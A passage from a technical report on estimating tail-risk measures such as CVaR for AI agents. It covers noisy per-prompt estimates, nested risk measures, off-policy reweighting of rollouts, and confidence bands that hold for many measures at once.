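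The choice of unit can also make a model look safer when its users would notice no difference. Zhai and colleagues describe five classifiers, each 90% accurate, that make their mistakes on different inputs, so at least four of the five are right on any input. Each classifier is wrong on a tenth of the inputs, so its CVaR over inputs at $\beta = 0.1$ is 1. If the system picks a classifier at random for each query, no input has an error rate above 0.2, and the CVaR falls to 0.2. But a tenth of all answers are still wrong. Spreading the errors out helps if the worry is that some group of people always gets bad answers, but not if every wrong answer does the same harm.

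### Noise exaggerates the worst prompt

Per-prompt measures are also difficult to use because each prompt's failure rate has to be estimated. Suppose an evaluator runs model A ten times on each of the 100 prompts. The true failure rate is 0.01 on every prompt, but a prompt that fails once has an observed rate of 0.1, and there will almost certainly be at least one failure among the 1,000 runs. On average, the worst prompt's observed rate is about 0.14, fourteen times the true rate. With 1,000 runs per prompt, it is still about 0.019.

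The dual view of CVaR explains why the error goes upwards. The adversary reweights the prompts after seeing their noisy failure rates, so it favours prompts whose measured rates are high by chance. For a fixed set of prompts, the estimated CVaR of the failure rates is therefore, on average, at least as large as the true one. The direction is less certain for VaR, which is a quantile. *Sequential Design and Spatial Modeling for Portfolio Tail Risk Measurement* (2017) reports that one cannot tell whether a quantile estimate will be too high or too low without knowing some details of the problem.

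Financial analysts face the same problem when they simulate many market scenarios and estimate a portfolio's value in each one by further simulation. *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020) notes that too few scenarios make the answer vary widely between studies, while too few simulations per scenario bias it. *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (2026) and *Functional Tensor Trains for High-Order Greeks and Exposure Tails* (2026) report that the bias shrinks only in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of simulations per scenario.

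Prompts correspond to scenarios and runs to simulations. With $N$ runs in total, the mean squared error of a quantile is roughly

$$\frac{a}{m^2} + \frac{b\,m}{N}$$

for some constants $a$ and $b$. The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance, which grows with $m$ because more runs per prompt leave fewer prompts. The sum is smallest when $m$ is proportional to $N^{1/3}$. A budget 1,000 times larger should therefore buy ten times as many runs per prompt and 100 times as many prompts. These formulas assume that failure rates vary smoothly across prompts, so they are only a rough guide for a test with a handful of very bad ones.

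A simple check is to rerun the prompts that looked worst and estimate their failure rates from the new runs alone. For model A, the new estimate would average 0.01. In general, it tends to underestimate the failure rate of the worst prompts, because the first round may have picked the wrong ones. The first estimate is too high on average, so the two together give a rough range.

### Nested risk measures

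So far the risk measure has looked only at the end of a run. A nested risk measure is applied at every step. If $\ell_h(s)$ is the loss at step $h$ in state $s$, the risk from that point on is

$$V_h(s) = \ell_h(s) + \rho\big(V_{h+1}(S_{h+1}) \,\big|\, S_h = s\big).$$

The calculation starts at the last step, where the risk is the final loss, and works backwards. If $\rho$ is the mean, this gives the ordinary mean of the total loss, but if $\rho$ is CVaR, the result usually differs from the ordinary CVaR of the total loss.

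If a loss of 1 occurs with probability 1/4 and $\beta = 0.5$, the ordinary CVaR is $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$. If a single draw at the first step decides the outcome, the nested CVaR is also 0.5. But suppose the loss occurs only if two fair coins, tossed one after the other, both land heads. After a first head, the loss has probability 1/2, so the CVaR at that point is 1. After a first tail, it is 0. These two values are equally likely at the start, and the worst half is 1, so the nested CVaR is 1.

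Rollouts of these two processes would produce the same final losses, so no calculation on those losses can give both answers. The difference grows with the length of the run. If the loss occurs only after ten heads in a row, its probability is 1/1,024 and its ordinary CVaR is about 0.002, but its nested CVaR is still 1.

Nested measures are used because they are time-consistent. If one plan is at least as risky as another from every possible next state, a time-consistent measure also ranks it as at least as risky now. Ordinary CVaR can violate this. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with $\beta = 0.1$. One run in ten reaches a bad state, where the agent can take a sure 0 or a gamble that gains 1 nine times in ten and otherwise loses 2. At the start, the bad state makes up the whole worst tenth of outcomes, so only its average matters, and the gamble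 is better by 0.7. If the agent recalculates when it reaches the bad state, the worst tenth of the gamble is a loss of 2, so it abandons the plan and takes the sure 0.

Nested CVaR prevents such reversals, but it can be extremely cautious. In a second example from Gagne and Dayan, an agent that uses it accepts a guaranteed loss of 4 to avoid a path with about a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 5. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) adds that nested measures are harder to interpret. Nested CVaR can't be described as simply as ordinary CVaR, which is an average over the worst runs.

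Beiglböck and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the only risk measures that are both time consistent and law invariant are the entropic ones, which include the mean and the worst case as limits. Entropic risk gives the same number for the single draw and the two coins.

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) already applies these measures when training language models on human preferences. Evaluating a model with them takes more than ordinary rollouts, because estimating the risk of a step generally requires repeated simulation from the same state, as Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*. For a software agent, that means saving the state of the machine partway through a task and restarting from it many times. A thousand ordinary runs are a poor substitute,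 because long transcripts rarely pass through the same state twice.

Some questions about averages also need more than final losses. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot that should divide its time evenly between two rooms. If the robot spends half of its runs entirely in one room and the other half entirely in the other, every run scores badly for evenness, but its time averaged over all runs is perfectly even. The paper applies risk measures to the per-run scores, whereas earlier work scored the averaged time. To score the averaged time, an evaluator has to keep the time spent in each room.

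### When a planning method misreports its own risk

Ordinary CVaR can also be computed backwards, if the tail fraction changes along the way. Let $P(s)$ be the probability that the next state is $s$. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(L) = \max_w \sum_s w_s \, \mathrm{CVaR}_{\beta w_s / P(s)}(L \mid s), \qquad 0 \le w_s \le \frac{P(s)}{\beta}, \quad \sum_s w_s = 1.$$

The adversary from the dual view divides its weight among the next states. A state that receives more weight has a larger share of its outcomes in the tail.

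The formula is correct for a fixed policy. In 2015 researchers turned it into a method for finding the policy with the best CVaR, by choosing the best action for each state and each tail fraction. Others built on the method, for example to plan the motion of automated vehicles. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the method can return a suboptimal policy.

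For example, an agent is equally likely to face an easy task or a hard one. It always loses 4 hours on the easy task. On the hard task it can be careful and lose 8 hours, or gamble and lose either 10 hours or nothing with equal probability. At $\beta = 0.5$, the careful policy has a CVaR of 8. The gambling policy loses 10 hours in a quarter of runs and 4 in half of them, so its CVaR, the average loss over the worst half of runs, is 7.

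The planning method returns 6.5, which no policy can achieve because a real agent has to act before the adversary reweights the outcomes. The method lets the agent adapt its action to the weights, so the agent is careful when the adversary puts little weight on the hard task and gambles when the adversary puts a lot of weight on it. The adversary does best with a weight of 0.625, where both actions have a CVaR of 8, and the total is $0.625 \times 8 + 0.375 \times 4 = 6.5$.

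In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) call the difference between the reported value and the policy's true CVaR the "CVaR evaluation gap". They prove that the reported value can make the policy look safer than it is, but never riskier. The gap is zero for policies whose actions do not depend on the tail fraction.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by running the returned policy many times and computing CVaR from the final losses. This estimate approaches 7 or 8, depending on which action the policy takes. The sampling error shrinks as the number of runs grows, while the evaluation gap would remain even if the planner knew every probability exactly. A developer who trains an agent with such a planner should therefore not quote its figure as a measure of safety.

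### Scoring a policy is easier than finding the best one

In the same example, an evaluator can use one set of rollouts to calculate the CVaR of the careful and gambling policies at every $\beta$. Gambling is better when $\beta$ is above 0.375, and being careful is better below that. But the comparison covers only the policies that someone has run.

Finding the best policy for each risk measure takes a separate search, and it may not be possible to combine the results into one policy. Godbout and Durand give an example with three actions, in which a different action is best at each of the initial tail fractions 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The 2015 method was meant to cover them all with one policy by tracking a running tail fraction. In this example the running fraction is 0.5 in all three cases, so the policy would have to take three different actions in the same situation. Godbout and Durand recommend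 training a separate policy for each level of risk.

Other search methods track the total reward so far, and the results of Hau and colleagues do not affect them. The total matters because an agent that has already lost nine hours may need to act differently from one that has lost none. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that planning with this extra information can optimise many measures, including CVaR, but they found a case where it fails. An agent can collect a reward of 1 and stop, or wait a step, and it tries to maximise the probability that its total discounted reward is above zero. Waiting one more step never lowers that probability, as long as the agent collects eventually. The planner can therefore choose a policy that waits forever, which earns zero reward however long it runs.

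## Weights by likelihood: scoring a policy that did not generate the rollouts

An evaluator can also use one policy's rollouts to estimate the risk of a policy that has never run. Suppose a developer changes an agent so that it asks for permission more often before deleting files. Running the new version a thousand times costs money and may break things, but the developer already has a thousand recorded runs of the old version. The developer can use them to estimate the new version's risk by giving more weight to the runs it would produce more often than the old version did, and less weight to those it would produce less often.

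The developer wants to know the risk of the target policy, $\pi$, using rollouts generated by the sampling policy, $\mu$. Many papers call the sampling policy the behaviour policy and write it as $\beta$, but this report uses $\beta$ for the tail fraction.

### The likelihood-ratio identity

The probability of a rollout is a product of the choices of the policy and the responses of the environment:

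$$P_\pi(\tau) = P(S_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(A_h \mid S_h)\, P(R_h, S_{h+1} \mid S_h, A_h).$$

Under the sampling policy the formula is the same, with $\mu$ in place of $\pi$. The environment's factors cancel when one probability is divided by the other, which leaves the likelihood ratio

$$w(\tau) = \frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_\mu(\tau)} = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(A_h \mid S_h)}{\mu(A_h \mid S_h)}.$$

An evaluator therefore needs to know how likely each policy was to take the recorded actions, but not how the environment works.

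For any function $g$ of a rollout,

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w(\tau)\,g(\tau)] = \sum_\tau P_\mu(\tau)\,\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_\mu(\tau)}\,g(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[g(\tau)].$$

If $g$ is the loss, this gives the target policy's mean loss. If $g$ is 1 when the loss is at most $t$ and 0 otherwise, it gives the target policy's distribution function at $t$. The sample version is

$$\hat F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{L_i \le t\}.$$

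Chandak, Niekum and colleagues derived this estimator for whole rollouts in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021), and Huang and colleagues independently derived it for single decisions the same year. The evaluator can calculate any law-invariant measure from this one curve.

### The ten rollouts under a new policy

Suppose the ten repair times from earlier sections came from the old agent, and the new agent's likelihood ratios, listed from the smallest loss to the largest, are 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.5. The new agent is half as likely to produce the run that lost 20 hours, and slightly more likely to produce the harmless ones.

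To combine the two kinds of weight, sort the losses and let $W_i$ be the sum of the likelihood ratios of the $i$ smallest, divided by $n$. Then apply the curve $\Psi$ of the chosen risk measure to these running totals:

$$\hat\rho_\Psi = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\Psi(W_i) - \Psi(W_{i-1})\right] L_{(i)}.$$

When every ratio is 1, $W_i$ is $i/n$ and the formula gives the ordinary rank weights. The table shows the calculation for CVaR at $\beta = 0.2$.

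| Loss | Rollouts | Ratio of each | Running total, old agent | Running total, new agent | CVaR weight, old agent | CVaR weight, new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

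The two worst rollouts now make up only 14% of outcomes, so the worst fifth also includes part of the rollout that lost 3 hours. The CVaR is $0.30 \times 3 + 0.45 \times 5 + 0.25 \times 20 = 8.15$, down from 12.5. The mean falls from 3.4 to 2.35 and the expected worst of two rollouts drawn with replacement from 5.74 to 3.96, while VaR stays at 3.

Chandak and colleagues point out that the common technique of multiplying each loss by its ratio and treating the products as ordinary losses corrects only the mean. Here it turns the loss of 20 into a loss of 10, which neither agent ever had. The products have the correct mean, 2.35, but their CVaR is 7.25 instead of 8.15.

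Unequal weights also make the sample less informative. Its effective sample size is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{100}{10.38} = 9.63,$$

so the ten reweighted rollouts are worth about as much as 9.63 fresh rollouts of the new agent. This number ignores the losses, however. The CVaR still depends on three rollouts, and a high effective sample size is no evidence that the tail estimate is accurate.

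### What the sampling policy must have tried

The identity divides by $P_\mu(\tau)$, so it fails for rollouts that the sampling policy could never produce. The support condition is that

$$P_\mu(\tau) = 0 \;\Longrightarrow\; P_\pi(\tau) = 0.$$

Any action the target policy might take must have had some chance of appearing in the record. Chandak and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that the sampling policy gives each such action at least some fixed minimum probability, which keeps the ratios bounded.

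Suppose the new agent has a tool that the old one lacked, uses it in 3% of runs, and loses 100 hours each time. These runs add 3 hours to its true mean loss, but reweighting the old rollouts cannot reveal them. The only sign would be a likelihood ratio that averages 0.97 instead of 1, and in most samples that gap could not be distinguished from chance. It is safer to compare the actions each policy can take before using the data. For example, developers often run language models with settings that exclude unlikely words, and rollouts generated that way cannot be reweighted to score a model that allows those words.

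The evaluator also needs the probability with which the sampling policy took each recorded action. This is only one number per action, so it is easy to log at the time, and different rollouts can come from different sampling policies. Recovering it later is much harder. If people made the original decisions, for instance, someone has to estimate the probabilities from the data. Chandak and colleagues explain that the resulting curve is biased but still converges to the truth if the record contains everything the decision-maker saw. Their example is an old automated loan system that used race or gender, which a new system is not allowed to use. The evaluator can still score the new system correctly if the old system's probabilities were logged, but if both they and the sensitive attributes are missing, even unlimited data may give the wrong answer.

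### When the weights do not sum to n

The likelihood ratios in the example sum to exactly 10, so the estimated curve ends at 1, as a distribution function should. Real ratios average 1 only over many samples, so in any one sample the plain estimate can end above or below 1, although it is unbiased at every $t$.

One simple repair, used by Huang and colleagues, is to clip the curve by replacing any value above 1 with 1. The other is the self-normalised estimate, which divides each ratio by the sum of the ratios so that the curve always rises from 0 to 1. Both repairs introduce some bias, which disappears as the sample grows. For example, self-normalisation gives a single rollout a weight of 1 whatever its ratio, so the new policy gets the same estimate as the old one.

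For losses, clipping can badly understate the probability of the worst outcomes. Suppose the new agent is twice as likely as the old one to produce the 20-hour run, so the run's ratio is 2 instead of 0.5. The ratios now sum to 11.5. The curve reaches 0.95 at a loss of 5 and would reach 1.15 at a loss of 20, but clipping stops it at 1. The worst run therefore gets a weight of only 0.05, the same as when its ratio was 0.5.

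A third option avoids this by estimating the chance of exceeding each threshold directly:

$$\hat S(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{L_i > t\}.$$

| Estimate, if the worst run's ratio is 2 | Chance of losing more than 5 hours | Mean | CVaR at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped distribution function | 0.05 | 2.35 | 8.15 |
| Self-normalised | 0.17 | 4.65 | 18.04 |
| Direct estimate of the tail | 0.20 | 5.35 | 20 |

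The clipped estimate is exactly the same for both agents, even though one is more dangerous. The error comes from applying a method designed for rewards to losses. A curve of rewards accumulates from the worst outcome to the best, so clipping removes weight from the best outcomes. If the same formula is used on losses, clipping removes weight from the worst outcomes instead.

The direct estimate is also less noisy in the tail. Huang and colleagues (2022) show that the variance of $\hat F(t)$ tends to be largest near the top of the range, while the variance of $\hat S(t)$ is smallest there. At a high threshold, nearly every rollout adds the noise in its ratio to $\hat F$, while only the few rollouts above the threshold contribute to $\hat S$. For example, suppose there are 1,000 rollouts whose squared ratios average 5, and the target policy exceeds the threshold 1% of the time. If the ratios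 are unrelated to the losses under the target policy, the standard error is about 0.063 for $\hat F$ and 0.007 for $\hat S$. An error of 0.063 is too large for estimating a probability of 0.01. Huang and colleagues also suggest computing both estimates and using whichever has the lower sample variance at each threshold.

Another approach is to shrink the largest ratios. Metelli, Russo and Restelli prove in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting* that with plain or self-normalised ratios, the error in a reweighted average that is exceeded with probability $\delta$ can grow like $\sqrt{1/\delta}$. The best achievable growth is like $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$, provided the squared ratios have a finite average. At $\delta = 0.001$, these factors are about 32 and 2.6. Their result applies to averages of bounded quantities, which include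 any single point on the curve.

One version of their remedy replaces each ratio $w$ with

$$\frac{w}{1 - \lambda + \lambda w},$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a ratio of 1 stays at 1 but a ratio of 100 becomes about 9. In a test with 1,000 draws from one bell curve, used to estimate an average under another, the mean absolute error was 5.84 with plain ratios and 2.06 with ratios shrunk by an amount chosen from the data. The price is bias. In a safety test, a rollout with a huge ratio and a huge loss may be the most important one in the record, and shrinking its ratio makes the target policy look safer. It would be sensible to report the result with and without shrinking.

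### Adding a model of the losses

Some evaluators can also predict losses with a model, perhaps one fitted to the same data or taken from a simulator. For a single decision, let $G(t; s, a)$ be the model's predicted probability that the loss is at most $t$ after action $a$ in situation $s$. The model-based estimate averages these predictions over the recorded situations and the target policy's actions:

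$$\hat F_{\text{model}}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G(t; s_i, \pi), \qquad G(t; s, \pi) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, G(t; s, a).$$

A model-based estimate uses no likelihood ratios, so its variance is low. But any error in the model carries over directly to the estimate, and the model is likely to be least accurate for actions that the sampling policy rarely took.

The doubly robust estimate starts from the model's prediction and uses the recorded losses to correct it:

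$$\hat F_{\text{DR}}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\, G(t; s_i, \pi) + w_i\big(\mathbf{1}\{L_i \le t\} - G(t; s_i, a_i)\big)\Big].$$

When the sampling probabilities are known, the corrections cancel the model's error on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if the model is wrong. A good model keeps the corrections small because the large ratios multiply smaller errors. The name refers to the case where the sampling probabilities also have to be estimated. The estimated curve then converges to the true one if either the probability estimates or the model converges to the truth.

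A good model cannot remove all the noise, because it reduces only one of the three parts of the variance formula in the 2021 paper. That part comes from the sampling policy's random choice of actions. The other two come from random outcomes and the mix of situations.

The doubly robust curve also needs more correction than the others. Suppose the model gives a 0.90 chance that the loss is at most 5 hours after the recorded action and a 0.95 chance under the target policy. Suppose also that the ratio is 1.2. If the rollout lost 2 hours, it contributes $0.95 + 1.2 \times 0.10 = 1.07$ to the average. If it lost 20 hours, it contributes $0.95 - 1.2 \times 0.90 = -0.13$. The averaged curve can therefore leave the range from 0 to 1. It can also fall as $t$ rises, which is impossible for a true distribution function.

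Huang and colleagues repair the estimated distribution function by moving from left to right, keeping the highest value so far, and then clipping the result to lie between 0 and 1. Values of 0.30, 0.50, 0.45 and 1.03 become 0.30, 0.50, 0.50 and 1. They say the best repair is still an open question. For losses, this repair tends to make the estimate optimistic, because raising the function moves probability towards smaller losses. Working from right to left and keeping the lowest value so far would tend to make it pessimistic, which seems preferable for safety tests.

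### Experiments on single decisions

The 2021 paper tested these estimators on nine classification datasets that it turned into decision problems. Each example's features became the situation, and the possible labels became the actions. A policy earned a reward of 1 for choosing the correct label and 0 otherwise. The target policy was a trained classifier. In the main experiments, the sampling policy was a mixture of 10% target policy and 90% random guessing. The estimators used only the reward for the label that the sampling policy chose, but the experimenters could calculate the true distribution from the full set of labels and check the estimates against it.

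The experimenters repeated each test 500 times. On PageBlocks, where the model was fairly accurate, the doubly robust estimate needed about a tenth as much data as the plain and self-normalised ones to reach the same error. On OptDigits, the model was poor when data were scarce, and the doubly robust estimate did worse than the other two. It overtook them as the data grew and the model improved. The self-normalised estimate did about as well as the plain one or better, despite its bias.

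These results are good evidence about the noise from likelihood ratios, but weak evidence about tails. The rewards were only ever 0 or 1, so the mean, variance and CVaR all depended only on the probability of a 1. On PageBlocks, every estimator had almost no error for CVaR at a level of 0.5, probably because the paper's formula averages the best half of rewards, and that average is exactly 1 for any classifier that is right more than half the time.

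Chandak and colleagues tested whole rollouts with a wider range of outcomes, using simulated diabetes treatment, a recommender system, and a robot-like agent that could only partly observe its position in a grid. With enough data, their estimates came close to the true mean, variance, quantiles and CVaR in all three. Their error bounds took more data to tighten for variance and CVaR than for the median, because variance and CVaR depend heavily on rare outcomes. Their bounds and those of Huang and colleagues cover many measures at once, as the next section explains.

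### Why long rollouts are difficult

A rollout's likelihood ratio is a product with one factor per step, so small differences between policies compound. Suppose the sampling policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, while the target policy chooses the first with probability 0.6. The ratio for each step is 1.2 or 0.8, and its average square is $(1.44 + 0.64)/2 = 1.04$. For a rollout of $H$ steps, the average square of the full ratio is $1.04^H$, so $n$ rollouts have an effective sample size of roughly $n/1.04^H$.

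| Steps | Average squared ratio | Approximate worth of 1,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.48 | 676 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 141 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 20 |
| 200 | 2,551 | less than 1 |

An effective sample size cannot really be below 1, so the last row means that a handful of rollouts hold nearly all the weight. A typical 200-step rollout takes each action 100 times and has a ratio of $0.96^{100}$, or about 0.017. The target policy would take the first action about 120 times, and such a rollout has a ratio of about 56. The sampling policy takes the first action 120 times or more in only about 3 rollouts out of 1,000. The estimate therefore depends on whether a few of these rollouts are in the record, and on what their losses were.

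The problem is worse if the target policy always takes the same action in a given situation, because a single different action in a rollout makes that rollout's ratio 0. If the sampling policy has a 95% chance of choosing the target's action at each step, only about 1 in 28,500 rollouts of 200 steps has a nonzero ratio.

This is a severe problem for language models, which make a random choice for every token (a short piece of text). The weight for a 200-token reply is a product of 200 ratios, and an agent's transcript may contain many thousands of tokens. Plain reweighting is therefore unlikely to work between two separately trained models, even if they behave similarly. It has a better chance when the new policy differs at only a few steps, for example because of a new rule about when to ask for permission, since the ratio at every other step is 1.

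A cleverer formula cannot solve the problem in general. Huang and colleagues prove in the 2022 paper that, for large enough samples, every estimator has some problem on which its expected error, measured as the largest gap between the estimated and true curves, is at least

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]}{n}}$$

for some constant $c$. The clipped estimate already matches this rate up to a constant factor. For CVaR the corresponding bound is larger by a factor of $D/\beta$, where $D$ is the size of the range of possible outcomes. Doing better requires extra information, such as a good model of the environment.

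The same paper extends the doubly robust estimate to many steps for this reason. The extension rests on the fact that the total loss from step $h$ onwards is at most $t$ exactly when the loss after that step is at most $t$ minus the loss $\ell_h$ at that step. Ignoring discounting, the estimate for one rollout is

$$\hat F_h(t) = \bar F_{s_h}(t) + \frac{\pi(a_h \mid s_h)}{\mu(a_h \mid s_h)}\Big(\hat F_{h+1}(t - \ell_h) - \bar F_{s_h, a_h}(t)\Big).$$

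Here $\bar F_{s}$ is the model's predicted distribution of the remaining loss from state $s$, and $\bar F_{s,a}$ is its prediction after action $a$. The calculation starts at the end of the rollout, where the remaining loss is 0, and works backwards. At each step it corrects the model's prediction using what happened next.

In problems where no two histories lead to the same state, a perfect model gives this estimate the lowest variance that any unbiased estimate can have. That minimum still includes the squared ratios of the earlier steps, multiplied by the randomness of the environment, so some of the compounding remains when the environment is unpredictable.

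Huang and colleagues tested the method on two 200-step tasks, a walk along a cliff edge and the simulated diabetes treatment. On both tasks, the doubly robust estimates were more accurate than every estimate based on ratios alone. With very little data, the model alone was sometimes more accurate still, although it predicted one tail of the distribution well and the other poorly. On the cliff task, where the outcomes were costs, estimating the upper tail directly gave a far more accurate CVaR than the ordinary weighted curve did.

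### One set of rollouts for several policies

Developers often want to compare several candidate policies, but pooling all their rollouts to score one policy can reduce the effective sample size. Suppose policy A takes the first of two actions with probability 0.8, policy B takes it with probability 0.2, and each has made 500 single-step runs. To score A, an evaluator could weight A's own runs by a ratio of 1, and B's runs by a ratio of 4 for the first action and 0.25 for the second. The pooled sample has an effective size of about 471, compared with 500 for A's runs alone.

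Dividing by each action's overall probability in the pooled runs fixes the problem in this example. Half of the runs came from each policy, so the first action had an overall probability of 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 gives ratios of 1.6 and 0.4, and the effective sample size rises to about 735 for each policy. Chandak and colleagues mention this kind of method as a way to reduce variance and relax the support condition, since only one of the sampling policies needs to have tried each action. The method requires knowing the probability of every recorded action under all the sampling policies, including those that did not take it.

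Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, go further and design a new sampling policy to serve all the targets. In the one-step case, if action $a$ has payoff $q(a)$ and the targets are $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_K$, the sampling policy that minimises the total variance of the estimated means is

$$\mu(a) \propto \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(a)^2\, q(a)^2}.$$

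The method favours actions that some target policy takes often and that have a large effect on the payoff. For longer tasks, it estimates the corresponding quantities from existing data.

The test used ten target policies taken from the training of reinforcement learning agents. In two grid worlds, the shared sampling policy needed 126 and 131 episodes to match the accuracy that separate testing reached with 1,000. Pooling the targets' own episodes needed 1,264 and 1,568, more than testing each target separately. In simulated robot tasks, the shared sampling policy saved about 90% of episodes. The savings depend on the targets being similar, which a developer can check beforehand with existing data.

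However, the method is designed to estimate means, and computing CVaR from the same rollouts would be risky. A sampling policy that is efficient for the mean may generate few rollouts with rare, severe losses. It may also skip an action after which no further reward is possible, because that action cannot change the estimated mean. But rollouts that include the action would still have a total loss from their earlier steps, and the estimated distribution would omit those losses. An evaluator who wants the whole distribution should therefore require the sampling policy to give some probability to every action that any target policy might take.

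## Error bounds that hold for every measure at once

The estimates in earlier sections had no error bars. An evaluator usually adds them by computing a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in, say, 95% of repeated samples. This works well for one measure but is harder when the evaluator estimates many measures from the same rollouts.

Suppose an evaluator calculates five measures and a separate 95% interval for each, so that each interval misses its target in 5% of samples. If the misses never coincide, at least one interval is wrong in 25% of samples. Intervals from the same rollouts often miss together, so the true rate is probably lower, but the evaluator can guarantee only that all five are correct in at least 75% of samples. The standard remedy is to use 99% intervals, so that the five error rates sum to 5%.

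That remedy requires a list of measures fixed in advance. An evaluator who picks the tail fraction after seeing the losses has in effect tried infinitely many measures, and 5% cannot be split equally among them.

### One band around the distribution function

The alternative is to bound the error of the whole distribution function and derive everything else from that. For $n$ independent rollouts, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits the largest gap between the empirical distribution function $\hat F$ and the true one:

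$$P\Big(\sup_t |\hat F(t) - F(t)| > \varepsilon\Big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$, the accepted chance of error, gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.043, so in at least 95% of samples the true curve is within 0.043 of the estimated one at every threshold. With ten rollouts, $\varepsilon$ is 0.43, so the repair times from earlier sections narrow $F(2)$ only to between 0.27 and 1.

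If the true curve is inside the band, then every measure calculated from it lies between the lowest and highest values that curves in the band can produce. These bounds can fail only if the true curve is outside the band, so the confidence level holds however many measures the evaluator computes and whenever the evaluator chooses them. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) applies this to software that checks formal models by simulating them, and notes that it gives guarantees for means, quantiles, CVaR and entropic risk together "without splitting the confidence budget".

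In the middle of the distribution, a band that covers every threshold is only about 40% wider than a standard interval for $F(t)$ at one threshold. Where the true value is 0.5, the band has a half-width of 0.043, compared with 0.031 for the single interval. The errors at neighbouring thresholds come from nearly the same rollouts, so covering all the thresholds requires less extra width than their number suggests. In the tail, the difference is much larger. Where the true value is 0.99, the single interval has a half-width of about 0.006, but the band's is still 0.043, about seven times as wide.

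### From the band to each measure

Huang and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, turn the width of the band into an error for each measure. A risk measure is Lipschitz with constant $K$ if, for any two distribution functions $F$ and $G$,

$$|\rho(F) - \rho(G)| \le K \sup_t |F(t) - G(t)|.$$

By the Lipschitz condition, if the estimated curve is within $\varepsilon$ of the true curve with probability at least $1-\delta$, then with at least the same probability every Lipschitz measure is within $K\varepsilon$ of its true value, where $K$ is that measure's Lipschitz constant.

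For losses between 0 and 1, the mean is the area above the distribution function:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \int_0^1 (1 - F(t))\,dt.$$

An error of at most $\varepsilon$ at every point, over a range of width 1, changes the area by at most $\varepsilon$, so the constant is 1. CVaR has a similar formula,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta = \int_0^1 \min\!\left(\frac{1-F(t)}{\beta},\, 1\right) dt,$$

and dividing by $\beta$ magnifies the error to as much as $\varepsilon/\beta$. For variance, Huang and colleagues prove a constant of 3.

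| Measure, for losses in [0, 1] | Constant | Error with 1,000 rollouts | Rollouts for an error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.043 | about 740 |
| Variance | 3 | 0.13 | about 6,600 |
| CVaR at β = 0.05 | 20 | 0.86 | about 295,000 |
| CVaR at β = 0.01 | 100 | 4.3 | about 7.4 million |

The error bound for the mean is 0.043, exactly what Hoeffding's inequality, the usual bound for an average of bounded quantities, gives for the mean alone. Covering the other measures as well therefore doesn't loosen the bound on the mean. The bound for CVaR at $\beta = 0.05$ is nearly useless, because an error of 0.86 covers most of the range from 0 to 1. At $\beta = 0.01$ the bound is larger than the whole range.

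The variance figure is also weaker than it looks, since the variance of a loss in [0, 1] can't exceed 0.25. Here, though, this is partly because the constant is larger than necessary. As one moves gradually from $F$ to $G$, the variance changes at a rate of at most $2\varepsilon\int_0^1 |t - m|\,dt$, where $m$ is the current mean, and this never exceeds $\varepsilon$. A constant of 1 is therefore enough, which lowers the error bound to 0.043.

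CVaR has no such fix. If one policy always has a loss of 0 and another has a loss of 1 in 4.3% of runs and 0 in the rest, their distribution functions differ by at most 0.043, but their CVaRs at $\beta = 0.05$ differ by 0.86.

The 2021 paper's switch of conventions for CVaR also affects this constant. The paper gives it as $1/\alpha$, which is right only if $\alpha$ is the tail fraction, but its CVaR formula treats $\alpha$ as a confidence level such as 0.95. Putting 0.95 into the constant gives an error of 0.045 instead of 0.86, which makes a very poor estimate look good.

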